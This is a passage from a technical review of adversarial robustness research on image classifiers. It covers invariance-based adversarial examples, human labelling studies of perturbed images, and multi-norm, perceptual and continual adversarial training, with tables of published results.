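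This warning is limited because the networks were trained against changes of 2/255, while the transfer test allowed 16/255. Even at 5/255, a direct PGD attack left most of the adversarially trained networks with an accuracy below 13%, so the experiment compares them far outside the range in which their training protects them. At 16/255, an attack on a robust network may also visibly change what the image shows, and some of the shared answers counted as mistakes would then be correct. Repeating the test at 2/255 would show whether the effect matters within the training budget.

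### Tests that could separate the explanations

Adversarial examples should transfer differently depending on whether they come from shared features, bugs or superposition. Bugs, by definition, hardly transfer, so the strong transfer between adversarially trained networks counts against bugs as the main explanation for large perturbations. This agrees with Crawford and colleagues' scores at 16/255 and above. The transfer is weaker evidence about attacks within the usual budget, where they found many more bugs.

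The relabelling experiment can show whether adversarial perturbations are features or bugs, but it cannot distinguish the features account from the superposition account. Gorton and Lewis also expect a network to learn something useful from relabelled adversarial examples, because on their account the perturbations consist of real features that overlap with the target. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a perturbation towards "cat" contains patterns typical of cats, whereas on the superposition account it can consist of unrelated features that the network stores in directions overlapping with those for cats.

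Crawford and colleagues' score also can't show whether an attack on the overlaps between features counts as a feature or a bug. It would count as a feature if networks from different random starting points arrange their features in similar ways, because the attack would then fool all of them, and as a bug if the arrangements differ. Comparing the overlaps in several such networks would show which is the case.

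Another test, possible with existing tools, uses SAM, which removes most of the bugs under weak attacks but leaves the features as fragile as before. If bugs come from superposition, sparse autoencoders should reconstruct a SAM-trained network better than an ordinary one. If they don't, bugs probably have a different cause. The most direct test would be to reduce superposition in a full-sized network without adversarial training and see whether the network becomes harder to attack, but no method for doing this exists yet.

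## Human labelling of perturbed images

A benchmark counts an attack as successful when the model's answer no longer matches the original label. This is fair only if the true class stays the same everywhere within the budget. The benchmark has labels only for the original images, so researchers have to ask people what the altered ones show. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though most people would agree with it, while a model that still answers "horse" is marked right, although the image has become an invariance-based example.

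### Building an invariance-based example

The experiments in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* had no limit on the size of the change. They used an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. Only a small part of the list, the logits, determines the classification. The researchers combined the logits from one image with all the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152. The researchers attributed the problem largely to cross-entropy, which trains a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to use the remaining evidence.

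Without a limit on the size of the change, the attack can be trivial. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who starts from an 8 could present another digit that the model misreads as an 8, so they limit how much the attacker can change the image.

Jacobsen's 2019 paper gives a simple example with a limit on perturbation size. A classifier for handwritten digits first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so the rounding reduces accuracy only slightly and undoes most changes smaller than half the brightness range. But two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after rounding, and the classifier must then give both the same answer.

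Tramèr and colleagues use a more general procedure. In their example, it turns an 8 into a 3 while changing as few pixels as possible:

1. Collect the training digits that are not 8s, leaving out the least typical fifth of the training set.
2. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%.
3. Pick the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which here is a 3.
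4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range.
5. Group the marked pixels into clusters. Here there are three, so there are eight ways to apply some clusters and leave out others.
6. Score the eight candidates with a generative network that has learned what each digit looks like, and keep the best.

Only one of the three clusters matters in this example. Another candidate also turns the 8 into a 3, but it adds unnecessary pixels at the bottom. Choosing among clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful examples changed about 26 of 784 pixels.

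For an ℓ∞ budget, the procedure picks a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moves every pixel towards it by at most ε. Neither version uses a model, so researchers can test any number of models on the same images.

### The MNIST labelling study

Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in a pixel editor. The table shows how often people's label changed, in per cent.

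| Budget | Automated attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55 | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

The first figure doesn't fit the 70% rule, because Tramèr and colleagues also report that 34 of the 100 ℓ0 images kept their original label and 18 produced no consensus, which would bring the total to 107. The text of Jacobsen's earlier version gives 48 changed labels, which brings the total to 100. For ℓ∞ at 0.3, it gives 14 instead of 21. The higher figures may count every image for which a new digit was merely the most common answer.

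The hand-made images matter more for the benchmark. At a budget of 0.4, one person with a pixel editor could change the class of 88% of the digits, so the box of allowed images around most digits contains one of a different class. At 0.3, a common budget for MNIST, the same is true for at least a quarter of the digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often various models agreed with people on the images whose label had changed. The table shows this agreement alongside ordinary robust accuracy, both in per cent. ABS compares an image with a generative model of each digit, Binary-ABS rounds the pixels first, and ℓ0-Sparse uses a sparse Fourier transform.

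| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 25 pixels | Agreement, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 33 | 51 | 0 | 80 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 56 |
| PGD, ℓ2 2 | 1 | 5 | 19 | 40 | 27 |
| ABS | 8 | 14 | 18 | 43 | 58 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 | 8 | 63 | 47 |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 8 | 19 | 27 | 45 | 38 |

The two models with the highest ℓ∞ robustness never agreed with people at a budget of 0.3. This fits the trade-off between sensitivity and invariance, but the sample is small. If the 21% success rate means 21 images, the undefended model's 33% agreement is only seven images. The ℓ0 results fit the trade-off less well, because Binary-ABS is the most robust model but agreed with people more often than two of the less robust models.

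The comparison with an undefended model also depends on the model chosen. In Jacobsen's version, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 images, slightly fewer than ABS or the ℓ∞ PGD model did. Tramèr and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 agreed with people on 80%, while the defended models' scores stayed the same.

A more controlled experiment, in which Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4, gives better support for the finding. The networks agreed with people less often as the budget rose. Training also made them more invariant to perturbations larger than the budget, without making them robust to those perturbations. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on invariance-based examples of that size.

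Certificates don't help with this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model that was certified to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated images with changes up to that size, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate is valid, but it covers the original label, so it guarantees a wrong answer when people see a new digit.

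### Training on both kinds of example

An obvious remedy is to add invariance-based examples to the training data with their new labels. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST with a small convolutional network. They generated the images with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm but found its labels unreliable, so they asked ten people to label 500 of the images and used the most common answer for each.

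They added the images either in a second stage of training or together with PGD examples from the start. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean digits, 100 PGD examples with a budget of 0.3, and 100 hand-made invariance-based examples.

| Training | Clean | PGD examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| PGD | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary, then invariance-based, algorithm's labels | 7.9 | 7.8 | 25.9 |
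| PGD, then invariance-based, algorithm's labels | 92.0 | 17.4 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary, then invariance-based, people's labels | 95.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 |
| PGD, then invariance-based, people's labels | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both kinds together, people's labels | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training in sequence partly undid the first stage. With human labels, the PGD-trained network gained 9 points on invariance-based examples and lost 37 on PGD examples. Training on both kinds together gave a better balance. Compared with PGD training alone, it gained 13 points on invariance-based examples and lost 10 on PGD examples.

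The algorithm's labels clearly did harm, but they may not fully explain why accuracy on clean digits fell to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. The PGD-trained network was given the same kind of labels and still classified 92.0% of clean digits correctly, so unstable training may have contributed.

Rauter and colleagues calculate that joint training gives the highest overall accuracy when invariance-based examples make up between 43% and 90% of attacks. But with equal numbers of both kinds of attack, joint training scores 75.0% and PGD training 73.4%, a difference too small to establish with 200 test images. On invariance-based examples, joint training recovered some of the accuracy that PGD training had lost, but no version of it did better than ordinary training, which used no such examples.

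Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce excessive invariance without new labels by rotating and shifting the training digits before adding the ℓ∞ perturbation. This brings digits of different classes closer together, which makes it harder for a model to learn to ignore the differences between them. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

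### Attacked CIFAR-10 images

The MNIST budgets are about ten times as large as the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so results on MNIST don't show whether CIFAR-10 images keep their labels after an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images that their leading model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members classified each attacked image and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was the fourth labeller. The three people later classified the clean versions too.

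On average, the human labellers classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of AutoAttack images no longer fit their label comes from this figure.

The attack accounts for only part of that 10%. The labellers' accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean ones. The photographs are tiny, and the model had misclassified 632 of them without any attack. Subtracting the labellers' mistakes on clean images leaves a net effect of about 6% of the test set.

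Bartoldson and colleagues also sorted the images individually, calling an image valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of these (about 280), most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the model. The others were too ambiguous to recognise.

There are enough images for such an estimate, but too few labellers. All three were colleagues who knew the purpose of the study, so their answers can't show how people in general would respond. Each did at least 21% worse on the attacked images, so the effect doesn't depend on one careless labeller, but its size might change with a different group. The attack also targeted only one model, and attacks on other models will spoil different images. The match with the scaling-law plateau adds little support, because the plateau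 is uncertain.

The largest gap is that nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly. If an attack changed what some of these show, the assumption that people would get them right is too generous. The missing labels also affect the corrected benchmark score. Bartoldson and colleagues raised their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% by removing 727 invalid images, all of which the model had misclassified. If 500 of the images it classified correctly were also invalid, removing those too would lower the score to 78.3%.

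Invalid images can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like a dog, or a mixture of the two, after the weaker attack used in training. Adversarial training would still teach the model to label it "horse". They don't estimate how often such images occur.

### Larger studies of what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations made with an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original category, while perturbations made with an ordinary network had little effect. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11%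 by guessing. The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the disruption, which was much the same at 800 milliseconds.

These perturbations are much larger than benchmarks allow. Changing every colour value in one of these images by 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, gives an ℓ2 size of only about 6. The study therefore doesn't show that ImageNet benchmark images are invalid. But it does suggest that invalid images might be a particular problem for robust models, because fooling such a model seems to require changing features that people also use.

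An earlier experiment suggests the same. In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018), Mechanical Turk workers labelled attacked versions of 10,000 test images. Perturbations made against an undefended model didn't change the label, but high-confidence perturbations made against the defended model did. Only one worker saw each image, so the researchers couldn't tell a real change of class from a careless answer.

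Outside Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the evidence that perturbations of exactly 8/255 change an image's class is mostly anecdotal. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people labelled the attacked image of a house as a road and the attacked image of the sea as a mountain, as the model did. Fort chose both images, so they show that such cases exist but not that they are common.

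Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, used a much larger sample but a different question. They showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each had been altered. People detected more than 80% of perturbations at 8/255 but missed most of the smallest ones. The participants had seen examples beforehand and were looking for changes, so casual viewers would probably notice fewer. People who notice a perturbation may also still recognise the bird.

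The newest study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), tests whether robust models classify images as people do beyond the norm budget. It used a generative network to make 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten judging each image. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas a person's answer matched the majority of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

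The 50% average follows from the design, because the two classifiers give opposite answers on every image, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The experiment does show that none of the four classifiers was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that Reznik and colleagues hadn't used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

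Among those 17 models, agreement with people showed no clear relation to robust accuracy. On MNIST, agreement was lower for more robust models, but those images stayed within a perturbation budget and were designed to make invariant models fail. The generated images have no such limit, and adversarial training does not directly train a model to classify them.

### Model errors and faults of the test

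Bartoldson and colleagues' labels divide the leading CIFAR-10 model's 2,629 failures into three groups. In 1,902 cases (72%), the labellers could still recognise the original class, so these are model errors. In roughly 280, most labellers gave the same answer as the model, so the test was at fault. The remaining 440 or so have no clear right answer, and a fair benchmark would leave them out. The first group may be somewhat too large, because one confident labeller was enough to place an image in it.

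Attacks on less robust models change less of what people see, so a larger share of those models' failures are probably genuine errors. The benchmark would then underrate the best models more than the others, and the true gap between them would be larger than the leaderboard shows.

A coding error can also invalidate a test. Fort found that code written to attack one defence used each round's altered image as the starting point for the next. The changes could therefore grow to 160/255, which is 20 times the stated budget of 8/255. The researchers who wrote the code confirmed the mistake. Failures on those images don't show whether the defence is robust at 8/255.

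Faults that raise a model's measured accuracy are harder to find, because researchers rarely check the images it gets right. On MNIST, such faults hid most of the certified model's disagreement with people. For CIFAR-10, outside labellers could classify a random sample of attacked images, including those the model gets right. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate a 10% rate of invalid images to within about two percentage points.

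## Tests with perturbations absent from training

PGD adversarial training and TRADES train a network to resist one set of changes, such as ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255, but an attacker can use others. To test how far this protection extends, researchers train a network against one threat model and attack it with another. If the attack succeeds, the protection doesn't cover the second threat model, provided people would still give the altered image its original label. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the network is protected, because researchers can't rule out attacks they didn't try.

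The result should also be compared with that of a network trained on the new attack, because some attacks are hard to resist even with such training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent for networks trained with ℓ∞ PGD, and the last column gives the accuracy after training on the new attack. The first two rows come from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), which used a training budget of 4/255. The others come from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), which used 8/255.

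| New attack | Under the ℓ∞ attack used in training | Under the new attack | Network trained on the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 noise | 71.0 | 16.4 | 66.2 |
| Either ℓ∞ noise or a rotation and shift | 71.0 | 8.7 | 65.7 |
| Small warps (StAdv) | 49.0 | 4.8 | 53.9 |
| Perceptual attack (LPA) | 49.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

The rotations go up to 30 degrees and the shifts up to 3 pixels. An undefended network gets 5.9% of images right under this attack, so ℓ∞ training hardly helped. StAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. LPA can change an image in any way, within a limit on a distance measure designed to imitate human perception.

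Adversarially trained networks can also fail when an attack uses the same norm as training but a larger budget. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked each one at six ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. They scored each network by summing its accuracy over the six budgets and dividing by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarially trained networks reached at each budget. A network trained at 1/255 scored 46.4%, and one trained at 16/255 scored 89.1%.

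### The theorem on conflicting norms

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no classifier can resist two kinds of perturbation at once. In their dataset, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. There are also d faint features, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ηy, where η is a constant α divided by √d. Let S∞ be all ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and S₁ all ℓ1 changes of up to 2. Then every classifier f satisfies

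$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R_{adv}(f; S_\infty) + R_{adv}(f; S_1)\right] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here R_adv is the error rate under the worst change in the set. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an average error of one half, so no classifier does better.

Suppose there are 10,000 faint features and η is 0.03. A classifier that adds them up gets a total of about 300y, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ1 change of 2 moves this total by at most 2, which barely affects accuracy. An ℓ∞ change of 0.06 can move it by 600, making the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands the ℓ∞ change, because 0.06 is too small to flip x₀, but an ℓ1 change of 2 can turn x₀ from +1 into −1.

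The proof extends this to every classifier by comparing two changes. The first lowers each faint feature of a positive input by 2η, which gives the faint features the distribution they have for negative inputs and leaves x₀ with its distribution for positive inputs. The second flips x₀ in a negative input, which produces the same overall distribution. A classifier therefore labels both altered inputs "positive" equally often, and that label is right for the first and wrong for the second. The same holds with the signs reversed, so the classifier's accuracies under the two changes add up to 100%. The worst-case changes can only lower this total.

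A second theorem covers ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. The features now lie on a grid, and the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, which hides it among the faint features. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction gives N = 49.

The conflict depends on the perturbation budgets, because each attack in the first theorem is just strong enough to reverse one group of features completely. Tramèr and Boneh describe other settings in which a non-linear classifier can resist both norms. They also caution that such simple data may not resemble photographs. Their CIFAR-10 results show a milder conflict, since a network trained only on ℓ1 noise kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise.

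### Average and maximum training

A developer who knows which attacks to expect can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. Write A_i(x) for the image that the i-th of n attacks produces from x. The losses are

$$L_{avg} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, A_i(x), y), \qquad L_{max} = \max_i L(\theta, A_i(x), y)$$

The average strategy trains on every attacked version of the image, while the maximum strategy trains only on the version with the highest loss. Both run every attack on every image, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

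They first needed a better ℓ1 attack. The steepest ℓ1 step changes a single colour value, so ordinary PGD makes slow progress on an image with thousands of them. Their attack, SLIDE, changes every value whose gradient is among the largest few per cent. The table gives the resulting accuracies, in per cent, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ1, 2000/255 | Either attack |
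|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Maximum | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Without a conflict, one network could match the specialists on both attacks and score up to 66.2% in the last column. The maximum strategy scores 5.1 points less than that. It also scores below the specialist for each attack, by 5.3 points under ℓ∞ noise and 3.7 points under ℓ1 noise.

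The loss of accuracy grows with the number of attacks used in training. When Laidlaw and colleagues used the maximum strategy on four attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring), accuracy under ℓ∞ noise was 25.7%, compared with 49.0% after training on ℓ∞ alone. Their perturbation budgets were larger, so the number of attacks does not explain all of the difference.

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise together, and it reached 52.4% accuracy against all three, although networks trained on a single type each scored above 70% against that type. They traced part of the failure to gradient masking. A network trained on ℓ∞ noise of 0.3 learns filters that output zero until a pixel's brightness passes 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient through these filters is zero and gives an ℓ2 attack no information about which pixels to brighten. The ℓ∞-trained network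 scored 78.1% under ℓ2 PGD but 11.3% once the test included an attack that needs no gradients. The threshold would also explain why the blind-spot attack worked so well on digits with grey backgrounds.

A network that resists each attack separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them. In Tramèr and Boneh's "affine" attack, the attacker uses a share β of one perturbation budget and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage. In the two-weight example, where the score is 0.7, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can lower the score by 0.6, as can an ℓ1 budget of 0.3 or half of each budget combined. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations does help the attacker, and cut the accuracy of the network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise caused a smaller drop, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

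Training on several attacks therefore mostly makes the network resist those particular attacks. Adding an attack to the training takes more computing time and somewhat reduces robustness to the attacks already included, and a mixture of two attacks that the network resists separately can still fool the network.

### Multi steepest descent and later methods

In the maximum strategy, each attack runs to the end without using what the others have found. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined them into one attack called multi steepest descent, or MSD:

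1. Start from the unaltered image.
2. From the current point, take one step in the steepest direction for each norm.
3. Project each result back into the budget for its norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then train on the final image with its original label.

The search can switch from one norm to another partway through, but the final perturbation always fits within at least one of the budgets.

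On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, models trained with MSD classified 47.0% of images correctly under every attack, a measure called union accuracy. The simpler strategies reached at most 40.6%. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% and the simpler strategies at most 42.1%. The MNIST gain may be smaller than it looks, because Tramèr and Boneh had already reported 52.4% for the maximum strategy at the same MNIST budgets, although they used different attacks and only 1,000 images.

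MSD is still a common baseline. *Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) uses a mixture of experts, in which a router chooses among several specialised sub-networks for each input. Its union accuracy over the three norms was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.84%. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 73.58%, so an attacker with a choice of three norms could still overturn almost half of its correct answers. *S2O* (2026) takes a multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh and adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets.

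These figures aren't always comparable across papers. *Generalist++* (2025), which compares its method with MSD and the later methods E-AT and RAMP, defines "union" as the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. An average can be well above zero even when a network fails completely against one attack. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network averages about 44% over its two attacks but withstands both on only 16.4% of images.

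Models that lead single-norm tests also seem to have much lower worst-case accuracy across norms. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points in a test of ten RobustBench models, which were weakest against ℓ1 perturbations. This figure is only a rough guide, because the paper measures the gap from average accuracy in the abstract but from ℓ∞ accuracy in the results.

### Perceptual adversarial training

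Instead of adding attacks one by one, a developer could train on every change that people wouldn't notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it with LPIPS, a distance based on the values inside a neural network. They call the method perceptual adversarial training, or PAT. To compare two images, they run both through a network, collect the values from its layers, normalise them and join them into one long list φ. The distance is

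$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Unlike latent adversarial training, which perturbs a network's internal values directly, PAT alters the image and uses internal values only to measure the change.

A study on Amazon Mechanical Turk tested the LPIPS distance by showing people an original image and an altered one for a second each and asking whether the two were the same. It collected about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks at three strengths. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. This correlation compares averages for each attack and strength, so it is weaker evidence about individual images. The study also asked only whether people saw a difference, not whether they saw a different class.

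The training loop resembles PGD adversarial training, but its attack is a fast version of LPA, the Lagrangian perceptual attack. For each image, the attack takes gradient steps to increase

$$\max_{i \ne y}\left(z_i(x') - z_y(x')\right) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; d(x, x') - \epsilon\right)$$

where z_i is the logit for class i and y is the correct class. The first part rewards the attack for raising a wrong class above the correct one. The second part costs nothing until the perceptual distance exceeds ε, and then grows with the excess. The full LPA attack also searches for the best λ and forces the result back inside the budget, but the training version skips both steps to save time.

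Laidlaw and colleagues tried two sources for φ. In "self-bounded" training, φ comes from the network being trained, so the distance changes as the network learns. In the other version, φ comes from a fixed AlexNet. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. "Any of four" is the percentage of images classified correctly under all four attacks listed before it.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | Any of four | LPA |
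|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Maximum, all four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT used none of the four attacks in training, yet the self-bounded version matched the network trained on all of them and took a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version did better still, and under warping it beat a network trained specifically on warps, which scored 53.9%. But compared with ordinary ℓ∞ training, the AlexNet version lost 15 points of clean accuracy and 20 points under ℓ∞ noise. On ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT reached 32.5% against five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training.

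This is better evidence of generalisation than multi-norm training provides, because the developer didn't need to know the attacks in advance. PAT seems to generalise because its perceptual budget already contains most of them. On ImageNet-100, nearly every image that was vulnerable to ℓ2 noise or warping was also vulnerable to LPA. Visible changes that leave the class intact, such as a sticker on part of the image, lie outside this budget, and PAT isn't designed to stop them.

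PAT is also weak within its own threat model. It covers a much broader set of changes than ℓ∞ training, but an attacker who searches that set thoroughly still succeeds on most images. Under the full LPA attack, the best CIFAR-10 network had 9.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and the best ImageNet-100 network had 2.4%.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Testing a defence on four attacks chosen by its inventors may make it look too strong. Kang and colleagues built a separate benchmark, ImageNet-UA, with six attacks that developers are asked to keep out of training: ℓ1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, simulated fog, simulated snow, and striped patterns called Gabor noise. In the fog attack, the attacker adjusts the random numbers in a standard fog-drawing algorithm until the network makes a mistake.

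For each attack, the benchmark computes the same kind of score as in the test of larger ℓ∞ budgets:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A at budget ε_k, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on that attack achieves. A score of 50 means the network keeps half as much accuracy as networks trained against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for the six unseen attacks. Budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

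| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ 16 and ℓ2 4,800 together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

ℓ∞ training at a budget of 4 tripled the score on unseen attacks, so some protection carries over. Raising the budget to 32 improved the ℓ∞ score by 16 points but lowered the score on unseen attacks by more than 10, so a developer who tested only with ℓ∞ noise would choose the network that is weaker against them. Adding ℓ∞ training to ℓ2 training doubled the computation and raised the best score on unseen attacks by only 0.2.

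Training methods that use no adversarial examples helped a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised the unseen score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2, with a clean accuracy of 95.1%. These networks were trained on the full ImageNet dataset, so their clean accuracy isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

The scores probably overstate robustness somewhat, because each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. However, perturbations at the largest budgets can also confuse people, so some failures there may not be real mistakes.

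Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 published CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. None of the defences had trained on all nine types. For each of the 180 attacks, they divided the defence's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. The best average across attacks was 67.76 out of 100, but when they scored each defence on its worst attack, the best result was 3.30. Since the ResNet-18's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the defence with that result classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, while random guessing would get 10%.

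Different defences scored best on average and in the worst case. The network with the best average was trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise with extra data. A network trained with TRADES on ℓ2 noise alone, plus a million synthetic images, came second with 65.44. The three-norm method without extra data scored 63.54, so data seems to matter at least as much as the number of norms. The two networks with the best worst-case scores were trained on perceptual attacks. PAT scored 3.04, and a version of PAT with an extra penalty scored 3.30.

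Elastic warps and StAdv were the hardest attacks. The best score on elastic warps was 38.48, whereas a defence specialised for them would score about 100. Dai and colleagues also found that longer perceptual training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because elastic attacks became more effective. Extra data raised the average and left the worst case roughly unchanged. These results date from 2023, but they are still a reason not to judge a defence by its average score over a list of attacks, because an attacker needs only one that works.

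### Continual robust training

A developer can also plan to update the model as new attacks appear. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) start with ordinary PGD adversarial training and fine-tune the network whenever researchers discover another attack. In their experiments, the initial training takes 100 passes through the data and each update takes 10. The network may be less robust for a short period after a new attack appears, but it must then recover without losing its resistance to older attacks.

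Fine-tuning a network only on a new attack reduces its robustness to the attacks it was trained on earlier. For example, a network trained on ℓ2 noise loses some of its ℓ2 robustness when it is then fine-tuned on StAdv. A developer can include the old attacks in the update, but this takes more computation.

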